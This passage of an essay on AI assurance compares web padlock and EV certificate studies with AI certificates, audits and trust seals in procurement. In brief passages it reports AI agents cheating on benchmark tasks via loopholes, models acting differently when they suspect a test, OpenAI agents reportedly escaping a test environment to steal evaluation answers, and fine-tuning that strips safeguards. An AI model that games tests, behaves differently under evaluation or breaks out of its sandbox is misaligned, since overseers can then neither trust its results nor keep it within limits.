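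Three percent is probably too low an estimate of over-reading among the public. The volunteers had mostly heard of the survey through technology news sites and the Chrome add-on store, and 90 percent were men. Felt and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how well Chrome users in general understand the symbols. Many answers are also ambiguous. Twelve percent wrote something like "the website is secure", which could mean that nobody can listen in or that the site is safe to buy from. Another 24 percent mentioned only "security" or "safety". The researchers reasonably counted such answers as at least partly correct, but they fit the broad reading as well as the narrow one.

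A later experiment in the same paper shows this, although its purpose was to choose words for Chrome's address bar. Respondents saw a mock browser window with a symbol, a short label and a blurred address, and said how safe they would feel about "the current website". When the window showed a green lock and the word "Secure", 69 percent felt at least somewhat safe, compared with 29 percent when it showed a black circle and "Not secure". Because the address was blurred, respondents had little besides the state of the connection to judge the site by. The scale also pushed them to make a judgement, as it had no "I can't tell" option. Still, a buyer who knows nothing else about a product may judge it in much the same way from a seal on the supplier's web page.

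In the end Felt and colleagues kept the green lock for encrypted connections, partly because users had already learned to look for it.

### Chrome hides the company name

Critics could fairly call the EV studies old, small and artificial. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on millions of people. The researchers all worked for Google. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name on EV sites for a randomly chosen 1 percent of users of its standard release, who saw only a padlock. Another 1 percent saw the name as usual. If people relied on the name, some of those who couldn't see it should have hesitated, for example before typing in a card number.

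| Behaviour | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to EV pages, as a share of all page visits | 6.18% | 6.18% |
| Forms submitted, relative to visits to EV pages | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, relative to visits to EV pages | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Visits on which the user opened the site-information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

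Only the last difference is statistically significant. People who saw the company name clicked on it more, but they barely interacted more with the panel that opened. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the larger target attracted accidental clicks, or that the name made people curious without affecting their decisions. They also looked separately at the 20 most popular EV sites. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, one site still showed an effect, where users averaged 14.3 visits when the name was hidden and 18.6 when it was shown. Hiding the name may have reduced confidence in that site, or the two groups may have happened to browse different amounts, which the visit count did not adjust for.

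The experiment leaves a gap in the case against EV. Everyone in it was on a genuine site with the correct address, so it simulates an attack in which only the company name is missing. It doesn't test whether a strange address would make somebody suspicious enough to look for the name. Users may also have reacted in ways that Chrome didn't record, such as entering a throwaway password. Given how flat the numbers are, I would be surprised if either possibility meant that the name worked as an everyday protection, but the name may have helped a few careful people.

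Thompson and colleagues also tested whether people could identify a website from its address. They showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at the address accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, which belongs to tinyurl.com, not Google. When asked to identify the website, 85 percent said Google and 13 percent answered correctly. Six alternative designs that drew attention to the true domain did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in. One participant relied on the wrong part of the address and felt very comfortable because it looked the way a Google address should.

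### A second "Stripe, Inc"

The company name could mislead even users who noticed it and took it seriously, as the security researcher Ian Carroll showed in December 2017. Stripe is a well-known payment processor incorporated in Delaware. Carroll set up a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it from Comodo CA, a large certificate authority. Bramus (2018), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, quotes Carroll as saying that he spent less than an hour on the work, $100 on incorporation and $77 on the certificate, which was issued about 48 hours after incorporation. The Kentucky Secretary of State's register entry, *Stripe, Inc*, dates the incorporation to 6 December 2017 and now lists the company as inactive.

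Carroll broke no rule in doing this. *Final part of phishing with EV* explains that each American state runs its own company register, so a company in Delaware has no exclusive right to its name in Kentucky. Comodo CA had to establish that a legal entity called "Stripe, Inc" existed and controlled the domain, and both were true. In *The power to revoke lies with the CA*, Helme calls the certificate "absolutely valid and properly issued".

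Anyone who opened Carroll's certificate could find Kentucky in it, but browsers didn't display the state. Chrome showed the company name and a country code, which was "US" for both companies. Safari showed the name in place of the address. Willison (2017), in *12th December 2017*, quotes Carroll's conclusion that an attacker would not even need a convincing domain name. Even the full certificate would have helped only visitors who knew that the famous Stripe was a Delaware company, and few of its customers can have known that.

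Thompson and colleagues tested whether a foreign country code beside a company's name would make people suspicious. They used login pages for PayPal and the bank HSBC, with 592 participants in the United States and 650 in Britain. Some saw the correct code, some saw none, and others saw the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The code made no significant difference to how comfortable they felt. At most 8 percent of any American group and 5 percent of any British group remarked on anything odd about it, and one person who noticed "MX" beside PayPal's name thought it seemed legitimate anyway. Far more people gave the padlock or "https" as a reason for feeling comfortable, up to 35 percent in one British group. No more than 2 percent of any group mentioned the EV certificate.

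A company name can be unhelpful even when nobody intends to deceive. The certificate for the personal finance site mint.com named "Intuit Inc.", its owner at the time. A customer who knew only the Mint brand might have found that name more worrying than reassuring. Another researcher had registered a company called "Identity Verified" and obtained an EV certificate for it, so that the browser would display the phrase as if it were the result of a check.

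Comodo CA revoked Carroll's certificate in March 2018. GoDaddy, another authority, then issued one for the same company and revoked it soon afterwards. An argument followed on Mozilla's security mailing list about whether the certificate was misleading. The thread begins with Hardeman (2018), *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*. The CA/Browser Forum's rules require an authority to revoke a certificate when it finds the information in it "inaccurate or misleading". Wayne Thayer of Mozilla thought the rule applied because the demonstration was meant to show that users would be misled. Eric Mill replied that the certificate correctly described Carroll's company. Hardeman, who took part as an interested outsider, answered that a true statement can still mislead, since most people who see "Stripe" will think of the payment processor.

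Ryan Sleevi asked whether the fault lay with browsers that showed only part of the information, and how a rule against shared names would affect a small firm that happened to have the same name as a famous one. Blaming the browsers seems the best diagnosis, because the attestation was true and reasonably complete, and the display dropped the detail that told the two companies apart. But Hardeman was right about the effect on visitors, since it makes no difference to them where the detail was lost.

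Comodo CA (2018) eventually sided with Carroll. It explained that an employee had revoked the certificate partly because Carroll had published an image of the real Stripe site beside an imitation. Senior managers then found no known attempt to deceive anyone, called the revocation an error and apologised. The company promised to train its staff to revoke certificates when a shared name is used deceptively or harmfully. This requires staff to judge the holder's conduct, which the check for an EV certificate does not cover.

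### Padlocks on phishing sites

By this time the padlock had lost any value it had as a sign that a site was honest. PhishLabs had found it on 49 percent of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2018. In the first quarter of 2021, PhishLabs put the share of phishing attacks using certificates at 82.7 percent, according to slides by Zezschwitz, a member of Chrome's security team. By May 2023 the share was "nearly all", according to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023).

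Phishers had adopted HTTPS along with everyone else. According to the same post, only 14 percent of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS in 2013. Ten years later, more than 95 percent of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used it. When nearly all honest sites and nearly all fraudulent ones have a padlock, the padlock can't help anyone tell them apart.

Felt and colleagues note that people used to regard HTTPS as a sign of a trustworthy site because a valid certificate was too much trouble for the typical phisher. Shoppers who took the padlock to mean an honest shop were often right, although no certificate authority had checked the shop's honesty. Then basic certificates became free, and the padlock stopped being a useful sign of honesty. Nothing on the screen showed this change, because the padlock's official meaning was still the same. In 2019 the FBI warned the public, "Do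 not trust a website just because it has a lock icon", as quoted in iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

### Browsers take the symbols away

In 2018 Apple became the first to stop showing the company name, and Safari coloured the domain green instead. Thompson and colleagues compared Safari's old and new designs in a survey of 595 people and found no significant difference in how comfortable respondents felt logging in.

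Chrome followed in 2019 with version 77, which moved the name to the panel that opens when a user clicks the padlock. In its notice of the change, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, argued mainly that the name can protect users only if they act differently when it is missing. Users did not become more careful with their passwords and card numbers when the name disappeared. Chromium also said that the name took up valuable space, could confuse people, and did not fit Google's plan to treat a secure connection as normal rather than as something to praise. It conceded that no single study proves the display completely ineffective or impossible to improve.

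The padlock lasted four years longer. Google had redesigned it in 2016, after the research by Felt and colleagues, hoping people would understand it better. In a 2021 study, only 11 percent of participants understood its precise meaning. When Google's researchers asked people to judge an imaginary online shop and click on whatever helped them, many clicked on the padlock. Chrome 117, due in September 2023, replaced it on computers and Android phones with a "tune" icon, a drawing of slider controls that suggests settings. On iPhones, where tapping the padlock did nothing, Google planned to remove it. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted pages as insecure.

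Someone who answered "it's secure" would presumably be among the 89 percent who missed the padlock's precise meaning, without believing that it guaranteed an honest site. The 11 percent figure is also consistent with the 3 percent that Felt and colleagues found, which counts only explicit statements of the broad claim, from a group with an unusual interest in technology. The true share of people who over-read the padlock probably lies between 3 and 89 percent, and neither study establishes it precisely.

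### The certificate authorities' case for EV

Certificate authorities had sold EV as a premium product, and they had evidence of their own. In *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse*, Saltaformaggio and Konte (2019) of Georgia Tech found that domains with EV certificates very seldom had links to online crime. Sectigo, which had issued Carroll's certificate under its old name, Comodo CA, announced the result in *Study finds 99 percent probability that websites with company branded address bars* and disclosed that it had sponsored the work. In *Root Causes 32* (2019), a Sectigo podcast episode from that August, the hosts cited research from two universities and asked why browsers were hiding a mark that criminals' sites so rarely had.

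The browser makers' evidence doesn't contradict this finding, because it concerns a different question. EV sites may well be unusually honest, but that doesn't help visitors unless they notice whether the company name is there. They also have to draw some conclusion when it is missing, which is hard. If, for illustration, 99.9 percent of EV sites and 99 percent of all other sites were honest, a site with no company name would still be honest 99 times out of 100. Amazon had no EV certificate when the security writer Troy Hunt returned to the subject in 2022, in a post quoted in *Extended Verification Certificates* (Tsai, 2022), so anyone who refused to shop without one would have had to give up Amazon.

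Criminals may have stayed away from EV because they found the checks too strict, or because they saw no point in paying for a name whose absence their victims wouldn't notice. If users had begun to rely on EV, criminals would have had more to gain from getting a certificate, and Carroll had already shown that it took only about $177 and two days. A low crime rate among EV sites while few people looked at the name is weak evidence of what the rate would have been if everyone had looked.

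Part of the case for EV survives this, because the verified name can still help an investigator, even in a panel that few people open. Hardeman also argued on the mailing list, in a point that deserves more attention than it got, that people want somebody independent to tell them a business is legitimate and will keep looking for that whatever browsers do. He predicted that if browsers stop showing EV, certificate authorities and less scrupulous companies will sell badges for the page itself, where browser makers have no say in the rules. Some participants searched the invented shops for security logos, which suggests that people would look for such badges.

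### Professional buyers of AI

A company buying an AI system is better placed to notice a missing certificate than a bank customer is to notice a missing padlock. The customer wants to see a balance, and security is a distraction from that, whereas for at least some of the people who approve a purchase, checking the supplier is the task. They may have weeks to do it, they can ask for the full report, and a procurement form with a line for certificates makes a missing one obvious. So the most dramatic result in the web studies, that 63 people typed their passwords without a padlock, is probably the least relevant to these buyers. But an inattentive buyer could still record that a certificate exists and never open the scope statement.

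It's less clear how the stakes compare. Schechter and colleagues found that people who used their own accounts behaved more securely than those who played a role. Of the first group, 36 percent went past the full-page warning, compared with 63 percent of the role players. A purchasing manager falls somewhere between the two groups. The manager spends an employer's money, and the harm from a bad AI system may fall on customers or job applicants, but a manager can also lose a job over a bad purchase, a risk the role players didn't face.

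Training helps less than one might expect. Thompson and colleagues cite research by Krombholz and others in which even website administrators had many misconceptions about what HTTPS protects against. General technical skill evidently doesn't teach people what a particular certificate covers. The source of the training matters too. Internet Explorer's help file came from the company that made the protection it described, and its readers came away too trusting. A buyer who learns about an AI certificate from a supplier's sales material is in a similar position. But a buyer has time for a proper explanation, and the evidence from the help file comes from a handful of people.

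The "Stripe, Inc" problem applies almost unchanged to AI certificates, because the name on a certificate may not match what the reader has in mind. A certificate may name a parent company, a subsidiary or "the agent", while the buyer is thinking of a particular product. Expertise alone doesn't resolve the mismatch, but the buyer can ask the supplier which legal entity, product and version the certificate covers, whereas a web visitor had nobody to ask.

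Buyers may also repeat the shopper's experience with the padlock. The first companies to pay for an AI certificate may well be more careful than their competitors, so buyers who treat the certificate as a sign of general quality would often be right. But their inference would depend on which companies apply rather than on what the certifier checked, and it would fail once certificates became cheap or customary. Google could see this happening to the padlock because it could survey users, hide a symbol from millions of them and measure what they did next. A certifier that issues a PDF rarely learns who reads it or how they interpret it.

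## How a narrow finding becomes a broad assurance

An AI supplier usually sends a buyer several documents about different things, and the buyer has to judge from them whether the product is safe to use. Suppose a hospital wants a tool that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes for the doctor to check and sign. The supplier has built the tool on a large language model from a big AI developer. When the hospital asks about safety, the supplier sends its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report on its cloud service, and the developer's system card for the model.

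We assume all three documents are genuine and competently prepared, and that the supplier included the note-taking tool in the scope of the first two. The table shows where the hospital can find answers to its questions.

| What the hospital needs to know | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the supplier have a working process for managing AI risks? | Yes | No | No |
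| Does the supplier restrict who can open the recordings? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the supplier delete recordings when it promised to? | No | Only if it chose the confidentiality or privacy category | No |
| Does the underlying model resist misuse? | No | No | Partly, for the version tested |
| Could hidden instructions in a referral letter mislead the tool? | No | No | Partly, for the model alone |
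| How often does the tool invent a drug or leave out an allergy? | No | No | No |
| Does it work as well for patients with strong accents, or through an interpreter? | No | No | No |
| Is the model in the tool today the one in the system card? | No | No | No |
| Do busy doctors catch its mistakes before they sign? | No | No | No |

The questions that matter most to a patient are mostly in the bottom half of the table, and the documents were never meant to answer those. Someone at the hospital makes a mistake when they put three good documents together and conclude that the tool is safe. There are six common ways to make this mistake, and a reader can easily combine several of them.

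### From the company to the model to the ward

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed auditing language models in three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, including its procedures, lines of responsibility and quality management. A model audit examines the model after its initial training, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An application audit examines a product that uses the model. It assesses whether the product's intended function is legal and ethical, and continues after launch to track the product's effects.

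Model audits are difficult because the auditor doesn't yet know what people will use the model for. Mökander and colleagues suggest that the auditor either inspect something that doesn't depend on the use, such as the training data, or test the model on many possible uses and combine the weighted results. They expect the second method to work better for judging performance. But it produces a kind of average over many uses, which may differ from how well the model performs in the one use a hospital has for it.

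"Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" argues that governance, model and application audits give effective assurance only in combination. In its assessment, governance audits directly reduce some risks, such as malicious use and certain leaks of sensitive data, but affect discrimination, misinformation and users' excessive trust only indirectly. The paper is a proposal, so it can't show that three coordinated audits would work in practice, but its three layers are very useful for sorting the hospital's folder.

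The ISO certificate and the SOC 2 report are evidence about the supplier's organisation and controls. They aren't governance evidence in the paper's sense, because the supplier didn't develop the model. The paper sets aside governance audits of companies that build on other people's models because there are too many such companies. The system card is evidence about the model, mostly from the developer itself. Nothing in the folder comes from an audit of the application, where a wrong dose would show up. A reader can therefore wrongly infer that the model is good because the supplier is well run, and then that the tool is good because the model is good.

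People in the payment-card industry have made the same mistake about what an assessment covers. Businesses that take card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the major card brands created to reduce fraud. Assessors examine the systems that handle card data, but they can miss a system if the business draws the boundary in the wrong place. In an interview, *Council CTO on Verizon's Payment Security Report* (Goodspeed, 2017), Troy Leach, then chief technology officer of the council that maintains the standard, said that some breaches begin in systems that nobody evaluated. He mentioned a wireless network that should have been part of an assessment but wasn't.

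This kind of error seems to be common. Verizon's *2018 Payment Security Report* draws on the company's work assessing firms and investigating breaches. Among breached firms, the usual failure under the standard's network-security requirement was poor separation between card systems and other systems, which led the firms to define the scope wrongly. In the hospital, the equivalent might be the link between the note-taking tool and the patient records. If the hospital's own contractor built that link, probably no assessment covers it.

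### From security to safety

A SOC 2 report is largely about security, but a hurried reader can easily mistake it for a finding about safety. Security controls don't prevent errors in what a tool writes. A supplier can encrypt every recording and strictly limit who may open it, and its tool can still write that a patient takes warfarin when she has just said that she stopped.

Even companies that work with a security standard every year can misjudge what it covers. According to Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report*, companies "all too often" assume that complying with the payment-card standard makes them secure. The standard is a set of minimum controls, and Verizon notes that it does not directly address an organisation's ability to govern and oversee its own data protection. Compliance and security, which these companies confused, are much more closely related than information security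 and clinical accuracy.

The word "safety" is also too broad to be much use to the hospital. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, has 17 benchmarks. Some measure how well a model's safeguards hold when people seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Another measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is probably more relevant to a note-taking tool, since a model that readily agrees with a doctor's slip of the tongue will write it into the record. A system card could devote many pages to weapons and still leave the hospital knowing little about the model's sycophancy.

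Vague names for the checks make misreading more likely. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report from the American civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, observes that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to expose its faults, but its purpose varies. An organisation looking for harms that nobody foresaw needs many kinds of tester who are free to explore, while one checking whether a known safeguard holds may do better with a few specialists. A supplier can truthfully write "red-teamed by experts" after either exercise. The hospital would want nurses, interpreters and doctors from several specialties to have tried the tool, but it can't tell from that phrase whether anyone like that took part.

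### From "we found nothing" to "there is nothing"

According to Verizon, passing a company's payment-card assessment means only that the assessor found no evidence of non-compliance during the assessment, which typically lasts a week or two. To conclude anything about the company's systems from that result, a reader needs to know how thoroughly the assessor searched.

If attempts to find a fault are independent and the fault appears with probability *p* on each one, a tester who makes *n* attempts will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In November 2026 Gray Swan ran a public contest to break the safeguards of AI models. The hardest model to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, whose safeguards failed on 0.3 percent of attempts. At that rate, a tester would find nothing 74 percent of the time with 100 attempts and 5 percent of the time with 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, because good attackers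 learn from their failures and poor ones repeat themselves, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The contest also shows how much a test's result depends on who does the testing. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, but only 1,179 of them had any success. About three quarters found nothing wrong with models that other people were breaking repeatedly. Many presumably gave up early, but a buyer who reads that "our testers found no way through" cannot tell which sort of tester the supplier hired.

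The same reasoning applies to the hospital. Suppose the supplier has checked 300 notes and found no invented drugs. If one note in 100 contained one, a random sample of 300 would still have about a 5 percent chance of turning up none. The supplier's clean result therefore doesn't rule out an error rate of nearly 1 percent. At a hospital that writes 2,000 notes a week, that could mean up to 20 notes a week with a drug the patient doesn't take. This assumes the 300 notes were typical of the hospital's own, and if they weren't, the rate could be higher.

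### From one version to the next

The supplier may have changed the tool since the tests reported in the system card, perhaps by switching to another model from the same developer. A buyer who knows only the brand may assume that one model's results are a fair guide to another's.

One of Gray Swan's benchmarks gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat, for example by exploiting a loophole to earn a good score without solving the problem. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported further results in December in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

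| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A buyer who relied on the brand would have done fine with the OpenAI and Anthropic models here but could have been badly wrong about Google's. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Gray Swan published its reports on the two only six days apart, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Neon. The buyer can't know in advance whether a brand's models will differ this much. These are different models, not successive updates of one, so the figures don't measure how much a routine update changes a model.

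Further training can also undo a developer's safety work. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on ten harmful examples, for less than a dollar, removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main commercial models. Even harmless examples weakened the safeguards somewhat. That model is long out of date and developers may have made the attack harder, but a supplier that has trained a model on thousands of clinical notes would still need to test it again before relying on the developer's results.

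Mökander and colleagues argue that one-off or periodic audits cannot give meaningful assurance about language models, because these models show unexpected abilities and some continue to learn. They also want continuous monitoring after release. Their claim about audits seems too strong as a general rule. As they note, a model stops learning once its developer has frozen it, so a careful test result will remain true of that exact model in that exact set-up. But the hospital can't tell whether it still has the same model or the same set-up.

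### From the test to the working day

A test result is useful to a buyer only if the system behaves in use roughly as it did in the test. Evaluators have a new reason to doubt that it will, because recent AI models often consider that they might be in a test, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a good result could mean either that it is safe or that it recognised the test, and the certificate would not show which.

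People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. eWeek's *Verizon* quotes Wade Baker, then director of risk intelligence at Verizon Business, as saying that companies facing a payment-card audit "suck in their gut for inspection and then exhale once it's all over". An auditor can return unannounced or ask for last month's logs, but it is less clear how to surprise a model that treats any unusual request as a possible test.

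Cheating also makes a test score a poor guide to how a system will perform in use. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. If nobody had noticed, a reader would have taken a score based on stolen answers as a measure of how well the agents could solve the problems.

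For a note-taking tool, ordinary differences between testing and use probably matter more than whether the model can detect that it is being tested. The supplier may have tested the tool on recordings of one doctor and one patient in a quiet room. On the ward, monitors beep, relatives answer for patients, and doctors turn away mid-sentence. Mökander and colleagues warn that a model that handles unexpected input badly may fail people unlike those in its training data. A hospital can check for such failures by trying the tool on its own wards.

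### From the report to the badge

Most full reports include some statement of scope, but it tends to disappear as people shorten the report for the next reader. InternetUA's article about the cheating tests is a small, innocent example. Its Ukrainian headline says roughly that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents "engage in fraud" far less than their competitors. Gray Swan had tested 20 particular models for cheating on set tasks, but the headline generalizes to the companies' agents and calls the cheating fraud. The article explains the test properly, so anyone who reads on can learn its scope, whereas a badge on a supplier's website may come with no explanation.

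Official commitments can have the same effect. In September 2026 the White House released an accord in which large AI companies agreed, among other things, to have outside auditors or evaluators assess their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires. Two developers could both truthfully say they had kept the commitment after assessments of very different rigour. Desai also describes how an evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, the AIUC-1 auditor, which would gain from stricter rules, but the warning is more believable because it also applies to the kind of report such firms sell.

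A procurement officer at the hospital might summarize the folder for the purchasing committee by writing that the supplier "is certified to the international AI standard, has an independent security report, and uses a model that outside experts tested before release". Each part of that summary would be true. The committee might then shorten it to "AI safety: satisfactory" in its minutes. Someone reading the minutes couldn't tell that the folder contains no test of the tool on an actual consultation.

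### "Scope laundering" and the payment-card record

In August 2026 a security practitioner with long experience of such assessments proposed the name "scope laundering" for this process. A claim that is true within its scope is conveyed or understood as a claim about everything the reader cares about, which can happen without anyone lying. The practitioner added that when people confuse the three audit layers, they always treat evidence from an easier layer as assurance about a harder one.

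The name is useful because it covers the seller's part as well as the reader's, while "over-reading" covers only the reader's. But "always" is an exaggeration. A hospital might see that Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs and reject a tool that uses the model only to draft text, which may offer few of the loopholes in Gray Swan's scenarios. That would also be a mistake about layers, but a pessimistic one. Suppliers have good reason to correct that mistake and little reason to correct one that flatters their product, so the flattering mistake probably lasts longer.

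The practitioner's main example is that no organisation whose payment-card breach Verizon examined from 2010 onwards was fully compliant with the payment-card standard at the time of the breach, although these organisations had passed their assessments. Verizon's reports confirm the claim about compliance. In 2017 Verizon reported that it had investigated nearly 300 payment-card breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found no fully compliant organisation. It repeated the finding a year later.

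The second half is shakier, because Verizon's finding concerns the firms' state at the time of the breach, not their earlier assessments. Some firms had never passed. Out-Law's *174 million records compromised in 855 data breach incidents last year* (2012) quotes an earlier Verizon report, which found that 96 percent of the breached firms subject to the standard in 2011 were not compliant. Many of these, mostly small businesses, had either skipped their self-assessment or failed to meet at least one requirement. Other firms fit the practitioner's description better, such as the companies eWeek mentions that were breached between annual audits, after the last audit had found them compliant. It is unclear how many of the nearly 300 cases are of each kind. The claim that the firms had passed therefore goes beyond Verizon's finding and is itself a minor case of scope laundering.

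The 96 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the later claim that no breached firm was compliant in any year since 2010. Perhaps the figure was based on each firm's latest assessment, and the later claim on what investigators found after the breach.

More seriously, investigators might have found every breached company noncompliant whatever the evidence. According to Vijayan (2015), the council behind the standard argued that a fully compliant company cannot suffer a breach, so a breached company cannot have been compliant. If investigators reasoned like that, "not one was compliant" would be true by definition. Verizon did better, since its investigators judged each of the standard's 12 requirements separately, and in 2017 two thirds of the breached firms met the one on network security. But an annual assessment involves more than 400 test procedures, so an investigator who already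 knows that something went wrong will probably find a failure somewhere.

As a rough comparison, Verizon found 11.1 percent of companies fully compliant at their interim assessment in 2012, 55.4 percent in 2016, and 52.5 percent in 2017. Even at the lowest of these rates, about 33 of the 300 breached firms would have been fully compliant, yet Verizon found none. Compliance may give some real protection, but investigators may also be stricter after a breach than assessors are before one, and the breached firms may have been smaller and weaker to begin with.

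The payment-card record is much better evidence that a true certificate goes out of date. Verizon found that nearly half of the companies that pass fall out of compliance within a year, many of them much sooner. Its example is a company that keeps card data on a separate part of its network but has no process for preserving that separation when it opens a branch or installs a new Wi-Fi router. Leach likewise told Goodspeed that compliance confirms a reliable defence "for that moment in time". None of this shows what customers believed when they saw that a shop was compliant, so the record supports the practitioner's point about scope better than the point about readers.

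### Buyers who already know the limits

A procurement manager might find this condescending. Professional buyers know that an ISO certificate doesn't provide the kind of evidence a clinical trial does. They collect certificates to have an answer if an insurer, an auditor or a regulator asks what they did before they signed. On this view, hardly anyone reads too much into the certificates, which serve their real purpose perfectly well.

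Many of the companies that hold certificates treat them as paperwork, and some buyers probably do too. In Verizon's data, half of organisations ran payment-card compliance as a standalone project, and 40 percent measured it only once a year, for the assessment. A buyer can also use certificates sensibly without believing anything false about them. Verizon says that compliance doesn't mean a company is secure, but that a finding of non-compliance is a strong sign that it is vulnerable. A hospital that turns away suppliers with no SOC 2 report may therefore avoid some of the worst ones.

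The doctors who use the tool never see the procurement manager's folder. They hear that the hospital approved the tool, and some will check its notes less carefully as a result. The manager's understanding of ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't help them unless the manager shares it. Even if the manager knows that the folder leaves a question open, nobody may be working on it, because the purchasing team and the clinicians may each assume that the other has tested the tool.

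Even as a defence, a folder of certificates shows diligence only if the person who later opens it accepts that the certificates dealt with the risk in question. Suppose a patient comes to harm because a note omitted an allergy. An investigator who reads the scope statements will see that the hospital asked about encryption and management processes but never about how often the tool leaves things out, so the folder protects the hospital only if the investigator overestimates what the certificates cover. A few weeks of trial use, in which doctors compared the drafts with the recordings and counted the errors, would protect the hospital better and also answer some of the questions in the bottom half of the table.

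## How people respond to AI seals, and which firms seek them

Researchers have run several experiments on AI seals since 2023, mostly by asking members of the public how much they trust an AI system with and without a seal. People have a reason to trust a system more when they learn that an outsider checked it, so extra trust doesn't necessarily mean they are reading too much into the seal. To find out whether they are, researchers also have to ask what people think the outsider checked, and few have done so.

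### Trust with and without a seal

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, representative of the census by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated how much they would trust AI for each, from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label for digital services, and rated the same two systems again as if both had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 points for high-stakes uses and 4.6 points for low-stakes ones.

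The paper gives effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.51, which it describes as small to medium. These compare the average change with how much the changes varied from person to person. The ratings themselves varied far more, and the nine-point rise in high-stakes trust is about 0.3 of their standard deviation. Even this may overstate the label's effect, because everyone rated the same systems twice with an explanation of the label in between. Participants could easily guess what the researchers were looking for, and no comparison group gave two ratings without seeing a label.

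*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which seals generally made no difference to trust. However, participants trusted the AI system more when they trusted the institution that issued the seal. That seems a sensible way to treat a seal, but it puts new AI certifiers that few people have heard of at a disadvantage.

The largest effects appear in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments. In the first two, with 128 and 232 volunteers recruited mainly through social media, participants imagined applying to a company that uses an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Separate groups saw MyJob with and without a simple label. On a seven-point scale, the label raised people's intention to use such a system by 1.1 points in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second.

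The third experiment had 846 participants, recruited to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant rated two AI systems, and half the participants saw a label on one of the two.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | First system, with label | First system, no label | Second system, when the first had a label | Second system, when neither had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
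| Goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label's effect on the first system ranged from about 0.4 standard deviations for intention to use to 0.8 for goodwill and integrity, and was similar for high and low stakes. But the description of every unlabelled system stated that it "has not received a certification label", which a real seller would be unlikely to say. Some of the gap may therefore exist because this statement lowered ratings of the unlabelled systems.

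In the last two columns, people who could compare the unlabelled system with a labelled one rated it as less competent and were less inclined to use it, although nothing about it had changed. The drops in its ratings for goodwill and integrity were not statistically significant. A vendor may therefore want a seal simply because a competitor has one.

People also respond to labels that aren't based on any assessment. For *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green light. Participants read that the colours stood for low, intermediate and high adherence to the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Pfeuffer deliberately gave no rule for awarding each colour and assigned the colours at random. Trust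 still rose steadily from red to green. Products with no light scored about the same as those with a yellow one. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly reacted more strongly to the colours, so familiarity with AI evidently didn't make them suspicious.

*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 644 people worked with an AI system that identifies bacterial infestation. Before they started, those with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Afterwards, these differences had faded, and trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, but certification also helped them follow its advice when the advice was correct.

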